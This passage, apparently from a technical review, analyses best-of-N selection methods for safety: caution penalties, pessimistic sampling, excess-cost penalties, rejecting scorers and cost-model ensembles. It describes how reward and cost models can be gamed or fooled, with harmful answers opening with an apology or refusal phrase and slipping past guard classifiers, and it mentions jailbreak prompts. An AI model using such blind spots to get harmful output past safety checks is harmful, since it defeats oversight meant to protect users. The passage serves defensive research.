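A limit on the whole distribution treats all unusual answers alike, including those the scorer judges correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise individual answers on which the reward model seems likely to be wrong. (Block is also an author of the two papers on whether best-of-N is optimal.)

Their method, called *caution*, adds a second network, the predictor. It learns to reproduce the features that the reward model computes at one of its internal layers. The predictor trains on ordinary answers from the reference model, so its predictions should be good for familiar answers and poor for unfamiliar ones. The score used for selection is

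reward − w · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. With a cost model, the penalty would be added to the cost. Training the predictor takes only prompts and sampled answers, with no human labels.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K and tested it on that benchmark and two harder ones, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Each cell in the table below gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

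| Test set | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The paper reports a 15.5% gain, which is the relative difference between caution's best accuracy and the baseline's accuracy at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. Compared with best-of-N at a well-chosen N, the gain is about 3 points. Accuracy with caution fell slightly from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising throughout.

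The penalty on its own beat the combined score on both harder benchmarks and came close to it on GSM8K, so picking the most typical answer was often better than using the reward model at all. This may be partly because typical answers follow the required format. The paper's main example contrasts a long, wrong answer that ignores the format with a short, correct one that follows it. That advantage would not carry over to avoiding harm.

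Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for lightweight predictors). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers. Using the features of a randomly initialised network as the target gave 74.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty weight.

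Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety but did not test it there. Whether it would help depends on how the reference model usually responds. If the model normally refuses a request for weapon instructions, refusals are familiar, and caution penalises a strange answer with a very low predicted cost. If an attack makes the model comply most of the time, harmful answers become familiar. An answer that opens with a standard apology and then gives the instructions might also look familiar enough to escape the penalty. Caution could also penalise an unusually good answer to a harmless request.

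### Cautious sampling after a safety filter

Wachi and colleagues apply the χ² limit to filter-then-rank. Their constrained pessimistic sampler discards answers that fail the filter, then picks one of the rest at random, with weights

max(0, (reward − m)/β).

The cut-off m makes the weights average one, and β sets how cautious the sampler is. The sampler also clips rewards to a fixed range, so a single extreme reward cannot dominate.

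Suppose the filter wrongly accepts the lesson in stealing. The accepted candidates are then a refusal with a reward of −2, the full harmless answer with a reward of 3, and the lesson with a reward of 4. Filter-then-rank returns the lesson every time. With β = 1, the cut-off is 2 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the sampler returns the lesson two-thirds of the time. With β = 5, it returns the lesson 49% of the time. A random pick would return it one-third of the time.

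The sampler's guarantee follows from a more general bound. Let κ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, as before, and let C be one plus the χ² divergence between the returned answers and a random pick among accepted ones. Then

|P(unsafe answer returned) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

The sampler keeps C at or below 1 + (range of the clipped rewards)/β, whatever the value of N. In the earlier two-answer example with κ = 1/10,000, filter-then-rank returned the unsafe answer 95% of the time after about 30,000 draws. A method with C = 2 would return it at most about 1% of the time at any N. The bound is much weaker when the filter lets more through. With κ at 9.1%, the average in the language-model experiment at N = 1, C = 2 allows an unsafe rate of up to 38%.

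In the toy simulation, the sampler largely prevented the rise in unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues show this in a plot, but the rate can be calculated from the toy's settings. If β is 1, as in their language-model experiment, the unsafe share settles at about 1.8%, compared with 99.96% for filter-then-rank at N = 8,192 and 2.5% for a random pick. The sampler succeeds because it barely uses the reward ranking. At this β, its average learned reward is only about 0.05 higher than that of a random pick.

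In the language-model experiment, when the Beaver reward model ranked the answers, the sampler's unsafe rate stayed closer to that of a random pick than filter-then-rank's did. With the Skywork reward model, filter-then-rank's rate stayed closer. At N = 256, 8.7% of the sampler's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for filter-then-rank.

The reward example shows why this can happen. If the full harmless answer had a reward of 4 and the lesson had 3, filter-then-rank would always return the harmless answer, while the sampler with β = 1 would still return the lesson one time in three. The bound also means that a method that stays close to a random pick cannot become much more dangerous or much safer than a random pick. The gap of 1.9 points is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two rates are independent, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but its direction is as expected for a reward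 model that gives safe answers higher rewards.

Cautious sampling therefore helps when the reward model favours unsafe answers, but it makes less use of a good ranking when the reward model favours safe ones. A developer needs safety labels on high-reward accepted answers to tell which case applies. A developer who has those labels may well do better to replace a bad reward model, since switching from Beaver to Skywork cut the unsafe rate at N = 256 by about half. No sampler of this kind reduces κ, which depends on the filter.

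### Charging only for cost above the limit

Another approach is to change what the score rewards. In their best-of-10 test, Pandit and colleagues used an excess-cost penalty, which applies only to cost above a limit d, so lowering the cost of an answer that is already safe does not improve its score.

In the original pickpocket example with d = 0, the full harmless answer scores highest for every λ above 1/5, because neither it nor the refusal incurs a penalty. Under the weighted rule, the refusal scored higher once λ exceeded 5/3. A developer can therefore raise λ without making the system refuse more, as long as the cost model rates useful, safe answers below the limit. Ji and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of rule on Alpaca-7B is consistent with this reasoning.

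With a very large λ, the rule becomes filter-then-rank, except that it returns the lowest-cost answer when a filter would abstain. It has the same weakness as the filter, because a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores below the limit receives no penalty at any λ.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess cost stays below a chosen amount ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If rewards range from −R to R, λ must be at least 2R/ε, because a safe answer can have a reward as low as −R. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ must then be at least 200.

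Pandit and colleagues also used a version of the penalty in training, which shows that a heavy weight can still reduce helpfulness. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts moved below the limit, according to their own cost model. With λ fixed at 30, all answers did, but many had low rewards. They report a significant drop in helpfulness, which they attribute to heavy penalties on borderline answers. The loss may be smaller at inference time, because best-of-N can only choose among answers that the reference model already writes, whereas a language model in training can learn to stay well clear of the limit. Best-of-N would still reject borderline answers that the cost model wrongly puts above the limit.

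On 1,172 prompts, human reviewers preferred the trained system to Safe RLHF in about 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. The best-of-10 test also had human labels. But both comparisons changed the cost model and the language model along with the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

### Scorers that can reject every candidate

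Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, start from the problem that a scorer trained only on comparisons can pick the least bad of several bad answers. They give annotators an extra option, which is to reject all the answers shown. In their model, an annotator picks answer *i* with probability

exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)),

where R is the reward and the 1 stands for rejecting everything. An answer with a reward of zero is then exactly as attractive as no answer, so the system can abstain when every candidate scores below zero. The safety labels in Safe RLHF anchor the cost model at zero in a similar way.

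A fixed threshold is not enough when N is large, because there are more chances for a bad answer to pass. Rho and Lee define a false acceptance as a case where the best-scoring candidate passes the threshold but is unacceptable. They argue that adding bad candidates while the number of good ones stays fixed can only make a false acceptance more likely. On hard prompts, nearly all new candidates are bad, so the false acceptance rate rises with N.

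How long the false-acceptance rate rises with the number of draws, N, depends on how often the scorer accepts bad answers compared with how often good ones occur. Suppose 5% of draws are bad answers that the scorer accepts, 1% are good answers, and good answers always score higher than bad ones. The false-acceptance rate is then 5% at N = 1, peaks at 59% around N = 35, and falls back to 5% by N = 300. If bad answers can outscore good ones, the rate may never fall.

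Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N grows. They collect scores on hard prompts and set the threshold so that the best of N answers to such a prompt passes no more often than a single answer did with a threshold of zero. If a single answer fails 95% of the time at zero, then at N = 32 an answer must score above the 99.84th percentile of the collected scores. The system generates answers in small batches and stops as soon as one passes.

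One test used a small language model that continues film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. False acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though average quality improved. Two batches of 16 with stricter thresholds reduced them to 63.

The paper gives the number of test prompts as 1,000, but 210 false acceptances at the reported precision of 88.0% imply about 1,750 accepted answers. The rate of false acceptances per prompt is therefore uncertain, although the 70% reduction does not depend on the number of prompts. The same figures imply that the stricter thresholds also reduced the number of good answers accepted by about a third, from about 1,540 to 1,040.

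Returning nothing is usually an acceptable response to a harmful request, so this trade-off could suit a safety system better than a film-review writer. But a stricter threshold would not stop a disguised guide to which the cost model wrongly gives a very low cost. It could even make the guide more likely to be selected, as in the earlier example of a stricter filter.

### Combining several cost models

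An ensemble scores each answer with several cost models and combines the results, for instance by taking the highest cost. A harmful answer then gets a low score only if every model underestimates its cost. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the existing remedies for reward models and object that such methods need more computation or require estimating extra quantities.

The benefit of an ensemble depends on whether its models make the same mistakes. If three cost models each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, all three miss 0.1%. If they learned from the same data and share the same weakness, all three still miss close to 10%. Refusal phrases misled guard classifiers from several developers, so training the same architecture on the same labels with different random seeds would probably not remove that error. Models with different training data should disagree more often about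 disguised answers, but using the highest cost any model assigns would also combine their false alarms and push the system towards refusals. A useful test would compare the ensemble with its best single member at the same average helpfulness and have people label the answers each returns.
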